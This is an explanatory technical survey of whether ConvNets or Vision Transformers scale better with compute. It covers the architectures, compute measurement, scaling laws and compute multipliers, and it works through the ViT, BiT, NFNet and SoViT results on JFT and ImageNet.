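# ConvNets and Vision Transformers at scale: whether architecture matters given enough compute

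## How the two architectures work and what it means for one to scale better

Convolutional networks (ConvNets) and Vision Transformers (ViTs) are the two main neural network designs for recognizing what an image shows. Researchers disagree about whether the choice between them still matters when both have very large amounts of data and computing power. The choice may make no difference, or it may change how much computing power is needed to reach a given accuracy, or how fast accuracy improves as computing power increases.

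ConvNets led computer vision through the 2010s. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) then introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT) and reported that it needed less compute than a ConvNet to reach the same accuracy. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock et al., 2023) reported that an older ConvNet trained with about as much compute as a ViT reached comparable accuracy, and concluded that compute and data matter most.

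### Convolution and residual connections

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer uses adjustable weights to turn one array of numbers into another, and training changes the weights to make the final output match the labels. In a convolutional layer, the weights form small filters, often three by three. The layer places a filter over one spot of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and writes the sum to the matching spot of an output grid called a feature map. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights.

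This procedure has two assumptions about images built into it. The first is locality, which means that what matters for interpreting a pixel lies mostly next to it. The second is translation equivariance, which means that if a cat moves ten pixels to the right, the filter's response to it moves by the same amount. Built-in assumptions like these are called inductive biases, and these two greatly reduce the number of weights. A layer of 3 by 3 filters that takes 64 feature maps to 64 new ones has about 37,000 weights, whatever the size of the image. A layer connecting every value in 64 maps of 56 by 56 positions to every value in the next 64 maps would need about 40 billion.

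A drawback of ConvNets is that their early layers combine information only from small regions of the image. A value in the first layer depends on a 3 by 3 patch of pixels, a value in the second on 5 by 5, and a value in the third on 7 by 7. This region, called the receptive field, grows faster because ConvNets also shrink their feature maps, typically from 224 positions across to 7. Even so, the network combines information from opposite corners of an image only in its late layers, so ConvNets need depth.

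Very deep ConvNets were hard to train. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that a plain 34-layer ConvNet made more errors than an 18-layer one, 28.54% against 27.94%. The deeper network did worse even on its training images, which rules out overfitting as the explanation. In principle, some of its layers could match the shallower network while the rest passed their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution. The paper's solution was to add each block's input x to the output F(x) of its layers, giving y = F(x) + x, so that a block can pass its input through by pushing F towards zero. With these residual connections, which add no weights, the 34-layer error fell to 25.03%, against 27.88% for 18 layers. The researchers also trained networks of up to 152 layers, and their ResNets became the standard ConvNets of the following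 years.

### The Vision Transformer

The ViT is a Transformer with as few changes as possible from the architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced for translating text. A Transformer works on a sequence of vectors called tokens, so the ViT first turns an image into one.

A Vision Transformer cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16. This gives 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in total, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix projects each patch to a vector of fixed length, called a token. Liu, Mao and colleagues point out in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* that this step amounts to a convolution whose 16 by 16 filters never overlap. The network then puts one extra token at the front, whose final state summarises the image, and adds to every token a learned position embedding, a vector that marks the token's place in the sequence.

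The 197 tokens pass through a series of layers. Each layer applies self-attention, which lets tokens exchange information, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-step network that processes each token separately. Both operations have residual connections around them, which make deep networks easier to train, as in the ResNet. The original models were Base, with 12 layers and 86 million weights; Large, with 24 layers and 307 million; and Huge, with 32 layers and 632 million. ViT-L/16, for example, is the Large model with 16-pixel patches.

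In self-attention, each token produces three vectors by multiplication with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. Stacking them for all tokens gives the matrices Q, K and V, and the operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of tokens, high where one token's query resembles the other's key. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and each token's output is the average of all the values under those weights. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that the softmax barely responds to training. A ViT runs several such operations, called heads, side by side in every layer.

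The best-known drawback of self-attention is that its computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, because n tokens form n² pairs. According to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), when keys and tokens both have length d, computing the queries, keys and values takes on the order of n·d² operations, while scoring the pairs and averaging the values takes on the order of n²·d. Halving the width of the patches quadruples the number of tokens and multiplies the number of pairs by sixteen. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems. The computation for a convolution grows only in proportion to the number of positions.

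The quadratic part is small at the image sizes in this dispute, however. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) lists ViT-Base at 17.6 billion operations per image with 197 tokens and 78.5 billion with 785, so four times the tokens require about 4.5 times the operations. By the formula above, comparing pairs accounts for roughly 4% of the operations in the first case and 15% in the second, and the projections and MLPs account for the rest. Quadratic growth is therefore a weak objection to using plain ViTs on ImageNet, though it is a serious one for high-resolution images.

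The ViT drops most of what a ConvNet assumes about space. Its MLPs still treat every position alike, but any token can attend to any other from the first layer on. The image's two-dimensional layout is built in only when the image is cut into patches and when the position embeddings are adapted to a new resolution. Those embeddings start with no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn this during training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby patches ended up with similar embeddings. They also found that some heads in the early layers attended only to close surroundings, much as a convolution would, while others already attended to most of the image. Giving the network each patch's row and column in advance did not improve accuracy (64.0% against 64.2% in a quick ImageNet test), but removing position information altogether lowered accuracy by nearly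 three points.

A network with a correct assumption built in doesn't have to learn it from examples. This should help most when there are few examples, but the assumption could restrict the network when there are many. ViTs build in fewer assumptions than ConvNets, so they were expected to benefit more from very large datasets.

### Training data and tests

The usual test is ImageNet, a public set of 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. The score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's first guess is correct. Large models need more than 1.28 million images, so researchers first pre-train them on a larger dataset. The main experiments use JFT, a series of labelled image collections private to Google, so outsiders cannot repeat them exactly. The 2020 version of JFT had 303 million images in 18,000 classes. *Scaling Vision Transformers*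 (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) used nearly 3 billion images with about 30,000 labels, which are noisy because a semi-automatic process assigned them. Smith and colleagues used about 4 billion images.

After pre-training, researchers fine-tune the network by replacing its last layer with a new one for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and training the whole network a little further, usually on larger images. Few-shot evaluation is a check that takes less compute. Researchers freeze the network and fit only a linear classifier on its output, using perhaps ten labelled images per class. If they use least-squares regression, they can solve for the classifier exactly, without further training runs.

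How much more efficient one model is than another depends on the test. Zhai and colleagues found that a very small ViT had to see nearly 100 times as many images as a large one to match its ten-shot accuracy, but only about 20 times as many to match the large one after fine-tuning.

### Two ways of counting compute

Compute is commonly measured in FLOPs or chip-hours. FLOPs count the additions and multiplications a model requires in theory, while chip-hours measure how long the hardware actually ran. For Google's TPU chips, the unit is the core-hour, which is one core running for one hour. FLOP counts for the same model can differ by about a factor of two, because some papers count a multiplication and its addition as one operation and others count them as two. For example, Dehghani and colleagues list ViT-B/16 at 17.6 billion FLOPs, while Zhai and colleagues list it at 35.1 billion.

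More importantly, the two units can rank models differently, because FLOPs leave out the time chips spend fetching data from memory and waiting for one step to finish before starting the next. *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) reports that ResNet-50 processed 536 images a second on one Nvidia graphics chip, while EfficientNet-B0 processed 510. Yet ResNet-50 needs 4.1 billion operations per image, and EfficientNet-B0, a ConvNet from a family designed to use few operations, needs 0.39 billion. Dehghani and colleagues found the same kind of reversal across architectures. EfficientNets gave the best accuracy for their FLOPs, while Swin Transformers, which restrict attention to local windows, gave the best accuracy for their speed.

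The choice of compute unit mostly doesn't matter within one family. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) reports a correlation of about 0.99 between FLOPs and TPU core-hours across ViTs of different shapes. But when comparing families, the unit can change which one looks more efficient, and chip-hours also depend on the chip. Smith and colleagues put their largest ConvNet at 110,000 core-hours on TPU v4 and estimated 120,000 for a ViT of similar accuracy. On the older TPU v3, the ConvNet takes more core-hours than the ViT, about 250,000 (the paper prints "250", evidently missing a "k") against 210,000.

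*On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) defines computational efficiency as the share of a chip's peak speed that a model achieves, and shows that lower efficiency stretches the curve of accuracy against compute along the compute axis. Switching from FLOPs to chip-hours scales the compute of every model in a family by the same factor if they are all equally efficient, but it also changes the shape of the curve if efficiency varies with model size.

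### Constant factors and exponents

To compare whole curves, researchers fit a scaling law. The form that Zhai and colleagues used for ViTs is, in its simpler version,

E = a·C^(−b) + c

Here E is the error rate and C is the training compute. The error floor c remains however much compute one adds, for instance because some ImageNet labels are ambiguous or wrong. Compute can remove the rest of the error, a·C^(−b). The constant factor a sets the level of this removable error, and the scaling exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Ten times the compute divides the removable error by 2.2 if b = 0.35 and by 2.0 if b = 0.30. The law describes the best results at each compute budget, with model size and training length well chosen, not the progress of a single model during training.

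Suppose two families share the exponent 0.35 and the same floor, but one has a constant 20% larger. To match the other, that family must multiply its compute by the m that satisfies 1.2 × m^(−0.35) = 1. The solution is m = 1.2^(1/0.35), or about 1.7. This doesn't depend on C, so the family with the larger constant needs about 1.7 times as much compute whatever the model's size.

Now suppose that the floors are again equal and the curves meet at C = 1, but the exponents are 0.35 for the first family and 0.30 for the second. To match the first family's performance at compute C, the second needs C^(0.35/0.30), which is C^(1/6) times as much, a ratio that grows with C.

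| Compute of the better family | Extra compute needed: same exponent, 20% larger constant | Extra compute needed: exponents 0.35 and 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 times | none |
| 1,000 | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7 times | 10 times |

The ratio in the table is the compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute one architecture needs than another to reach the same result. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare language models. Plotting it against compute also distinguishes three possibilities for vision models. If architecture makes no difference, the multiplier stays at one. If architecture changes the compute needed by a constant factor, the multiplier is flat at some other value, which Chen and colleagues say is what the field has conventionally expected of architectural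 changes. If architecture changes the scaling exponent, the multiplier rises or falls with scale, and a modest difference at current scale becomes a large one as compute grows.

A comparison at one budget cannot show whether two families differ by a constant factor or in their exponents, and it can even favor the one that scales worse. If the family with exponent 0.35 has the 20% larger constant, it trails the other until C reaches about 38, then leads at every larger budget. Dehghani and colleagues point out that a method that reaches some quality in half the time may be slower to reach a slightly higher one, or may never reach it. They add that training cost reflects the whole training recipe, including the optimizer and schedule, so a difference between two curves may not come from the architecture.

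Testing at several compute budgets helps only if the budgets are far apart. In the example with unequal exponents, a tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by a factor of only 1.5, which a few badly tuned runs could hide. The floor makes differences even harder to detect at large budgets. For fine-tuned ViTs, Zhai and colleagues fitted a floor of 9% error, a constant of 0.26 and an exponent of 0.35, with compute in TPU v3 core-days. At 10,000 core-days, the removable error is about one percentage point, so a rival with a 20% larger constant would trail by 0.2 points. The sampling error of a 90% score on 50,000 validation images is about 0.13 points. Two networks can therefore look tied on ImageNet even if one needs 1.7 times as much compute to match the other.

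## 2020 to 2022: the evidence that Vision Transformers use compute better

### The headline comparison

The first evidence that ViTs use compute better came from models that Google researchers pre-trained on JFT, a dataset of 303 million images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported that ViT-L/16 reached 87.76% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet after 680 core-days of pre-training on TPU v3 chips. BiT-L, a ResNet, took 9,900 core-days, about 15 times as many, to reach 87.54%. A larger ViT, ViT-H/14, reached 88.55% in 2,500 core-days.

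Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues designed BiT-L, the largest model in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), for high accuracy on more than 20 tasks rather than to minimize pre-training compute. It is a 152-layer ResNet with every hidden layer widened fourfold, which gives it 928 million weights, three times as many as ViT-L/16. They trained it for 40 epochs, or passes through the dataset, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. ViT-L/16 was trained for 14 epochs using Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The two models therefore differ in size, training length and optimizer as well as in architecture.

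The ViT paper doesn't break down the factor of 15, but its appendix contains enough figures for a rough estimate. Training ResNet152x2, which is as deep as BiT-L and half as wide, for seven epochs took 563 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). Doubling the width quadruples the operations, so 40 epochs of BiT-L come to about 12,900 exaFLOPs, roughly 8 times the 1,567 for ViT-L/16. The remaining factor of about 1.8 would then reflect slower processing on the chips. (The ViT paper lists 30 epochs for BiT-L rather than 40, which would change the two factors to about 6 and 2.4.) Memory may partly explain the slower processing, since Kolesnikov and colleagues trained with only eight images per chip, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that large ViTs could fit bigger batches than ResNets.

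Much of the factor of 8 comes from how long BiT-L trained. Another large ResNet, ResNet200x3, reached 87.22% with 3,306 exaFLOPs. ResNet accuracy was levelling off by that point, and BiT-L used about four times as much compute to gain 0.3 points. ViT-L/16's score also benefited from fine-tuning on larger images and averaging the weights over many training steps. Without these changes it scored 87.12%, slightly below ResNet200x3, which didn't use them either and took 2.1 times as much compute as ViT-L/16.

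### How much data the ViT needed

The ViT's advantage also depended on the pre-training dataset. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained ViTs on ImageNet, on the public ImageNet-21k and on JFT, and compared them with BiT ResNets trained on the same datasets. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning. The ViTs again lacked the two refinements.

| Pre-training data | Images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 | BiT ResNet152x4 |
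|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 77.91% | 76.53% | not trained | 81.30% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 83.97% | 85.15% | 85.13% | 85.39% |
| JFT | 303 million | 84.15% | 87.12% | 88.04% | 87.54% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the larger ViT did worse than the smaller one, and both trailed the ResNet by more than three points. In *Transformers for Image Recognition at Scale*, Google's announcement of the work, Houlsby and Weissenborn (2020) attributed this to overfitting caused by the ViT's lack of built-in knowledge about images. They also reported that the best ConvNet trained without extra data at the time scored 85.8%.

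These datasets differ in content as well as size, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million images from JFT. They used the same training settings for every subset, deliberately added no regularization (measures against overfitting) for the smaller ones, and measured few-shot accuracy. ViT-B/32 did much worse than ResNet50, a network of similar speed, on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more. ViT-L/16 and ResNet152x2 showed the same reversal. This is expected of networks with fewer built-in assumptions, but the crossover point is specific to these training settings. Stronger regularization might have let ViTs overtake with fewer images.

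### The controlled study

To compare the architectures, the researchers pre-trained seven ResNets, six ViTs and five hybrids, which feed the output of a small ResNet into a ViT. All 18 runs used the full JFT dataset, Adam and the same batch size, and lasted 7 or 14 epochs. ViTs needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same average performance on five test datasets.

Adam was an unusual choice for ResNets, so the researchers compared it with SGD. Averaged over the test datasets, Adam did better than SGD by 0.5 points for ResNet50 and 0.3 for ResNet152x2. On ImageNet, ResNet50 did better with SGD (78.24% against 77.54%), while ResNet152x2 did better with Adam. The shared optimizer therefore doesn't explain the ViT's lead, though it may have slightly hurt small ResNets on ImageNet.

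The larger dispute depends more on whether the saving grows with scale, but the paper gives only a range of 2 to 4 times. Its appendix lists the accuracy and compute of all 18 models, and two pairs nearly match on ImageNet. In the smaller pair, ViT-B/32 scored 80.73% with 55 exaFLOPs of compute and ResNet101x1 scored 80.67% with 96, a ratio of 1.7. In the larger pair, the 14-epoch ViT-L/16 used 1,567 exaFLOPs and ResNet200x3 used 3,306, the ratio of 2.1 given above.

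The other ViTs have no exact match among the ResNets, but interpolating between the most efficient ResNets on either side (on a logarithmic compute scale) gives an estimate for each. The ratios below are calculated from the appendix; the paper does not report them. The last column shows the same calculation with ImageNet ReaL, a cleaned-up set of labels for the same validation images.

| ViT and epochs | Compute (exaFLOPs) | ImageNet accuracy | ResNet compute for equal accuracy | Ratio, ImageNet | Ratio, ReaL |
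|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32, 7 | 55 | 80.73% | 98 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| L/32, 7 | 196 | 84.37% | 450 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| B/16, 7 | 224 | 84.15% | 420 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| L/16, 7 | 783 | 86.30% | 1,820 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| L/16, 14 | 1,567 | 87.12% | 3,100 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

On the original labels, the ratio stays near 2 while the ViT's compute grows 28-fold, which is consistent with a constant factor. If the exponents had been 0.35 for ViTs and 0.30 for ResNets, with equal floors, the ratio would have risen from 1.8 to about 3.1.

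A smaller difference in exponents could still exist. Each point is a single training run, and a 0.3-point error in one accuracy score shifts a ratio by 10 to 20%. The choice of optimizer also matters. If SGD would have helped ResNet101x1 as much as it helped ResNet50, the first ratio would drop to about 1.5 and the series would rise slightly. ViT-H/14 can't settle the question because it was more accurate than any ResNet in the study, reaching 88.04% with 4,262 exaFLOPs.

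Hybrids of ConvNets and ViTs had an advantage over plain ViTs at smaller compute budgets, but it disappeared at the largest ones. A hybrid of ResNet50 and ViT-B/32 reached 84.90% accuracy with 106 exaFLOPs, while the plain ViT-B/16 used 224 exaFLOPs to reach 84.15%. The best hybrid and the 14-epoch ViT-L/16 both reached 87.12%, using 1,668 and 1,567 exaFLOPs respectively. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found this somewhat surprising because they had thought convolutional processing might help a ViT of any size.

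### How the advantage depends on the test

Over the whole table, the advantage ViTs have on ImageNet largely disappears on ReaL, which uses cleaned labels. ResNet152x2 scored 89.69% with 563 exaFLOPs of compute, while ViT-L/16 scored 89.43% with 783. The last ratio is unreliable because the large ResNets' ReaL scores are so close together that a change of 0.1 points would move it by about half.

The ViT's advantage is larger on other tests than on ImageNet. On Oxford-IIIT Pets, a test of identifying cat and dog breeds, ViT-B/16 scored 95.80% with 224 exaFLOPs, while ResNet152x2 scored 95.75% with 1,126 exaFLOPs, five times as much. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, ViT-L/16 at 783 exaFLOPs roughly matched ResNet200x3 at 3,306. These tests raise the average compute ratio to the published range of 2 to 4.

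How much compute ViTs save depends on the dataset used to evaluate them. The same pre-trained networks give a ratio of about 1 on ReaL, 2 on ImageNet and 4 or 5 on some smaller datasets. The ReaL result suggests that part of the ViT's lead on ImageNet comes from predicting labels that the cleaning later changed or supplemented, though the study did not test this.

### Scaling laws for ViTs

Dosovitskiy and colleagues saw no sign that ViTs' performance was levelling off and suggested scaling them further. Zhai and colleagues did so in 2021, training models of 5 million to 2 billion weights on datasets of 1 million to 3 billion images, with compute ranging from less than one TPU v3 core-day to more than 10,000. To save compute, they trained each model in one long run instead of starting from scratch for each duration. They lowered the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) slowly during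 the run, and at several points brought it down to zero to obtain a finished model.

They then took the best models at each budget and fitted a formula with one more constant than the basic scaling law:

E = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c

The constant factor a, exponent b and floor c work as before. The new constant d flattens the curve at very small budgets. Without it, the predicted error would approach infinity as compute approaches zero, even though a model that always guesses the most common class gets some images right. Zhai and colleagues call the law double-saturating because the curve flattens at both ends. They report three fits for ImageNet error, all with C in TPU v3 core-days.

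| Pre-training data and test | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFT, fine-tuned | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| JFT, ten-shot | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-21k, ten-shot | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 1.57 |

The first row corresponds to E = 0.09 + 0.26(C + 0.01)^(−0.35). It gives an error of 20.6% at 10 core-days, 14.2% at 100, 11.3% at 1,000 and 10.0% at 10,000, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces error by less than half as much as the one before. At zero compute the formula gives an impossible error of 139%, so it shouldn't be taken literally at the low end. The ten-shot fit on JFT gives a more plausible 90%. The researchers also note that the law fits some of their other tests imperfectly, including the Pets dataset.

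Following the curve requires a larger model as well as more compute, and large models need more data. After 4 million training steps, the tiny ViT-Ti/16 had a ten-shot accuracy of about 52%, whether it trained on 30 million images or 3 billion. ViT-L/16 reached 81.5% with 3 billion images, but with 30 million it peaked at 72.2% after 400,000 steps and then fell to 67.2%. Larger models also learned more from each image, as the previous section showed. A comparison between ViTs and ConvNets at large budgets is therefore fair only if both have enough data and both grow with the budget.

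These fits can't show that ConvNets scale worse, because Zhai and colleagues trained no ConvNets. They warn that their conclusions may not hold outside the ViT family. The exponents in the table range from 0.32 to 0.61 for a single architecture, depending on the dataset and the test, so 0.35 can't be compared with a ConvNet exponent from another paper unless both families were trained on the same data and tested in the same way.

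### ViT-G/14

The study's largest model, ViT-G/14, had 48 layers and 1.8 billion weights. After pre-training on nearly 3 billion JFT images, it reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet, and 84.86% with only ten labelled examples per class. Smith and colleagues put its pre-training compute at more than 500,000 TPU v3 core-hours, and that of ViT-g/14, a model about half the size, at 210,000. The smaller model reached 90.2% on ImageNet, so more than doubling the compute gained about a quarter of a percentage point.

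BiT-L used about 238,000 core-hours, similar to ViT-g/14, but its ImageNet accuracy of 87.54% was almost three points lower. This gap is weaker evidence against ConvNets than it looks, because the two models also had different data and training recipes. Zhai and colleagues found that switching from the 300-million-image JFT to the 3-billion-image version, with no other change, raised the ImageNet accuracy of both small and large ViTs by about one point. BiT-L had also trained well past the point where more epochs helped much.

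Among the earlier models that Zhai and colleagues list, the closest to ViT-G/14 on ImageNet was a ConvNet, EfficientNet-L2. It had reached 90.2% with Meta Pseudo Labels, a method in which one network produces training labels for another. On ReaL it was slightly ahead of ViT-G/14, at 91.02% against 90.81%. ViT-G/14 led BiT-L by nearly three points on ImageNet but by only 0.3 on ReaL, where BiT-L scored 90.54%. Zhai and colleagues took the small differences on ReaL as a sign that ImageNet was close to saturation. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings, ViT-G/14 scored 70.5% and BiT-L 58.7%. ViT-G/14 was clearly the better model there, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its architecture from the effects of its data and compute.

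### What the papers claimed and what readers inferred

The 2020 paper claimed that ViTs pre-trained on large datasets could match or beat the best ConvNets with much less pre-training compute. It did not fit a scaling law or claim a better exponent. Houlsby and Weissenborn described the reduction in compute as fourfold, which matches the ratio of chip time between BiT-L and ViT-H/14, and suggested that designs made specifically for images "may be unnecessary, or even sub-optimal". The 2021 paper claimed that error falls predictably as ViTs grow, and made no claim about other architectures.

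Many readers quickly went further. Synced's *Farewell Convolutions* (2020) collected reactions to the first paper from when it was still under anonymous review. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind responded with "farewell convolutions", and Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, saw "further steps towards deprecating ConvNets with Transformers". In January 2022, Liu and colleagues wrote that researchers usually attributed the gap between the two families to the "superior scaling behavior of Transformers".

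The controlled study supports a constant-factor advantage for ViTs over ResNets on most of its tests, but it provides little evidence of a better scaling exponent. It also used a ConvNet design from 2015, and weak ConvNet baselines were later a central part of Smith and colleagues' objection. They wrote that most researchers believed ViTs scale better, but that there was "surprisingly little evidence to support this claim".

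## 2021 to 2023: stronger ConvNets and the DeepMind test

### Better recipes and newer designs

Other researchers had suspected before Smith and colleagues that weak baselines made new architectures look better than they were. In 2021 Bello, Fedus and colleagues, in *Revisiting ResNets*, measured how much an old training recipe lowers a ResNet's accuracy. They took a 200-layer ResNet that scored 79.0% on ImageNet and changed only how they trained it, for example by adding stronger augmentation and reducing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Accuracy rose to 82.2%. Two small architectural changes then raised it to 83.4%, so the recipe accounted for about three quarters of the gain.

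Most of these changes reduce overfitting on 1.28 million images, so they would probably help less on JFT. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had also used the same optimizer and batch size for both families in their controlled study, so an old architecture explains the 2 to 4 times saving in compute that they found better than an old recipe does.

Liu and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 with a modern recipe, which alone raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then changed the architecture one feature at a time to make it more like a Swin Transformer, while keeping it a ConvNet. For instance, enlarging the filters from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 raised accuracy from 79.9% to 80.6%, and removing most of the nonlinear functions between layers added 0.7 points. The result, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%, against 81.3% for a Swin Transformer with similar FLOPs. After pre-training on 14 million images, the Large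 versions scored 87.5% and 87.3% respectively. This was good evidence that ConvNets could match Transformers at that scale, but even the 2020 version of JFT has more than 20 times as many images.

*MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) introduced a third architecture that also came close to the ViT, using neither convolution nor attention. The Mixer cuts an image into patches as a ViT does, then alternates between an MLP that processes each patch separately and an MLP that combines values across patches. Mixer-L/16 trailed ViT-L/16 by 4.4 points after pre-training on ImageNet, by 1.6 on ImageNet-21k and by 0.8 on the 300-million-image JFT. Accuracy rose with pre-training compute for every architecture the paper compared, and Smith and colleagues later cited it in support of their own conclusion. However, a large ResNet needed about four times as much compute as Mixer-L/16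 for nearly the same accuracy, taking 1,780 TPU v3 core-days to reach 84.7% while Mixer-L/16 took 450 to reach 84.8%.

### The NFNet

Smith and colleagues used the NFNet (Normalizer-Free network), which three of the four researchers had helped to design. In *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, Brock, De and colleagues (2021) aimed to remove batch normalization from the ResNet. Batch normalization rescales a layer's values using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. It keeps deep networks stable, but it takes time and memory and makes the output for one image depend on the others in the batch.

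An NFNet controls the size of its values in advance instead. Block i computes

h_(i+1) = h_i + α·f_i(h_i / β_i)

where h_i is the block's input and f_i is the function its layers compute. The number β_i is the standard deviation that the input should have at the start of training, which the designers can calculate without looking at any images. The constant α is small, typically 0.2. Each block therefore adds only α² = 0.04 to the variance, and 25 blocks in a row raise it from 1 to 2.

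This was not enough for stable training with large batches, so Brock and colleagues added adaptive gradient clipping. The gradient is the vector of adjustments that training proposes for a set of weights. For each unit of a layer, with weights W and gradient G, the method compares their lengths and shrinks the gradient if it is too long:

if ‖G‖ / ‖W‖ > λ, replace G by λ·(‖W‖ / ‖G‖)·G

With the usual λ = 0.01, a gradient's norm can be at most 1% of the norm of the weights it changes. With this limit, the networks trained stably on batches of 4,096 images. Versions with batch normalization were 20% to 40% slower to train and slightly less accurate.

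The designers also optimized for measured training speed rather than FLOPs. NFNet-F1 matched the 84.7% accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, an earlier ConvNet, and trained 8.7 times as fast. A larger model, NFNet-F4+, reached 89.2% after pre-training on 300 million images. *CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021) puts this pre-training at 1,860 TPU v3 core-days. By early 2021, therefore, a ConvNet had overtaken ViT-H/14, the best of the original ViTs, on the same dataset and with less compute. It did not overtake the larger ViTs that followed that year.

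### The scaling runs

Smith and colleagues trained the unchanged NFNet architecture on JFT-4B, the 4-billion-image version of JFT, after removing near-duplicates of ImageNet images. Their models ranged from F0 to F7+. Depth doubles from F0 to F1, from F1 to F3 and from F3 to F7, and a plus sign marks a wider version. They trained each model for several durations between a quarter of an epoch and 8 epochs, tuning the learning rate for each duration. Compute ranged from 400 to 110,000 TPU v4 core-hours.

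Smith and colleagues then measured the loss on 130,000 held-out JFT images. The best results fell close to a straight line on a log-log plot of loss against compute, as expected from a power law, but they did not report the line's slope. Some runs, particularly those of F7+, did worse than expected. They suspected the cause was their data pipeline, which could skip some images when a run was interrupted and restarted.

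For larger compute budgets, a reliable rule was to increase model size and the number of training epochs at the same rate. If compute is roughly proportional to their product, ten times the compute allows a model about 3.2 times as large, trained for about 3.2 times as many epochs. Above about 5,000 core-hours, the best runs went through the dataset more than once. *Getting ViT in Shape* found that the best size for ViTs grew slightly more slowly, by about 2.5 times for each tenfold increase in compute.

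### The match on ImageNet

Smith and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet for 50 epochs. The largest, NFNet-F7+, reached 90.3% accuracy after 8 epochs of pre-training, and 90.4% with repeated augmentation, which puts several altered copies of each image into a batch. The best NFNet without extra data had scored 86.8%, so large-scale pre-training helped.

They compared this result with three published ViTs: ViT-g/14 and ViT-G/14 from Zhai and colleagues, and SoViT-400m/14 from *Getting ViT in Shape*. *Getting ViT in Shape* searched for the best depth, width and MLP size for a given amount of compute. SoViT-400m/14 has 428 million weights, fewer than half as many as ViT-g/14, and was trained on more images for about the same total compute.

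| Model | ImageNet accuracy | TPU v4 core-hours | TPU v3 core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 90.3% (90.4% with repeated augmentation) | 110,000 | about 250,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2% | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3% | 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 280,000 | more than 500,000 |

The TPU v4 figures for the ViTs are estimates, since the original runs used TPU v3. By these figures, NFNet-F7+ matched the two smaller ViTs with slightly less compute and came within 0.15 points of a model that used 2.5 times as much.

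Smith and colleagues concluded that the most important factors for a "sensibly designed" model are "the compute and data available for training". They presented this as support for the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods that use growing compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. The lesson could also be used against ConvNets, because they build in human knowledge about images, namely locality and translation equivariance. Smith and colleagues instead take it to mean that such differences between architectures matter less than scale.

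This conclusion depends heavily on the condition that a model be sensibly designed, which a footnote defines as being expressive enough and having stable gradient propagation. BiT-L, which was very large and trained stably, appears to meet both requirements. Yet it used five times as much compute as NFNet-F4+ on the same dataset and scored 1.7 points lower. Some of that difference comes from BiT-L's long training schedule, but the definition does not obviously exclude models that are several times less efficient than others.

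### Differences in data, fine-tuning and hardware

Smith and colleagues did not train their own ViTs, so the models they compared differ in more than architecture. The ViTs were trained on the 3-billion-image version of JFT, and the NFNets on the 4-billion-image version. Counting repeats, NFNet-F7+ was trained on about 32 billion images, ViT-g/14 on 16 billion and SoViT on 40 billion.

Differences in fine-tuning are a more serious problem because the models' scores are so close. The NFNets were fine-tuned for 50 epochs with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they change slightly. SoViT was fine-tuned for 20 epochs with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, though on larger images. In Brock and colleagues' earlier tests without extra data, SAM raised NFNet-F5 from 86.0% to 86.3%. A similar gain for NFNet-F7+ would be larger than any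 gap between it and the ViTs in the table. The SoViT researchers also chose their settings on held-out training images and noted that choosing them on the validation set would have raised all their scores. Smith and colleagues do not say how they chose theirs.

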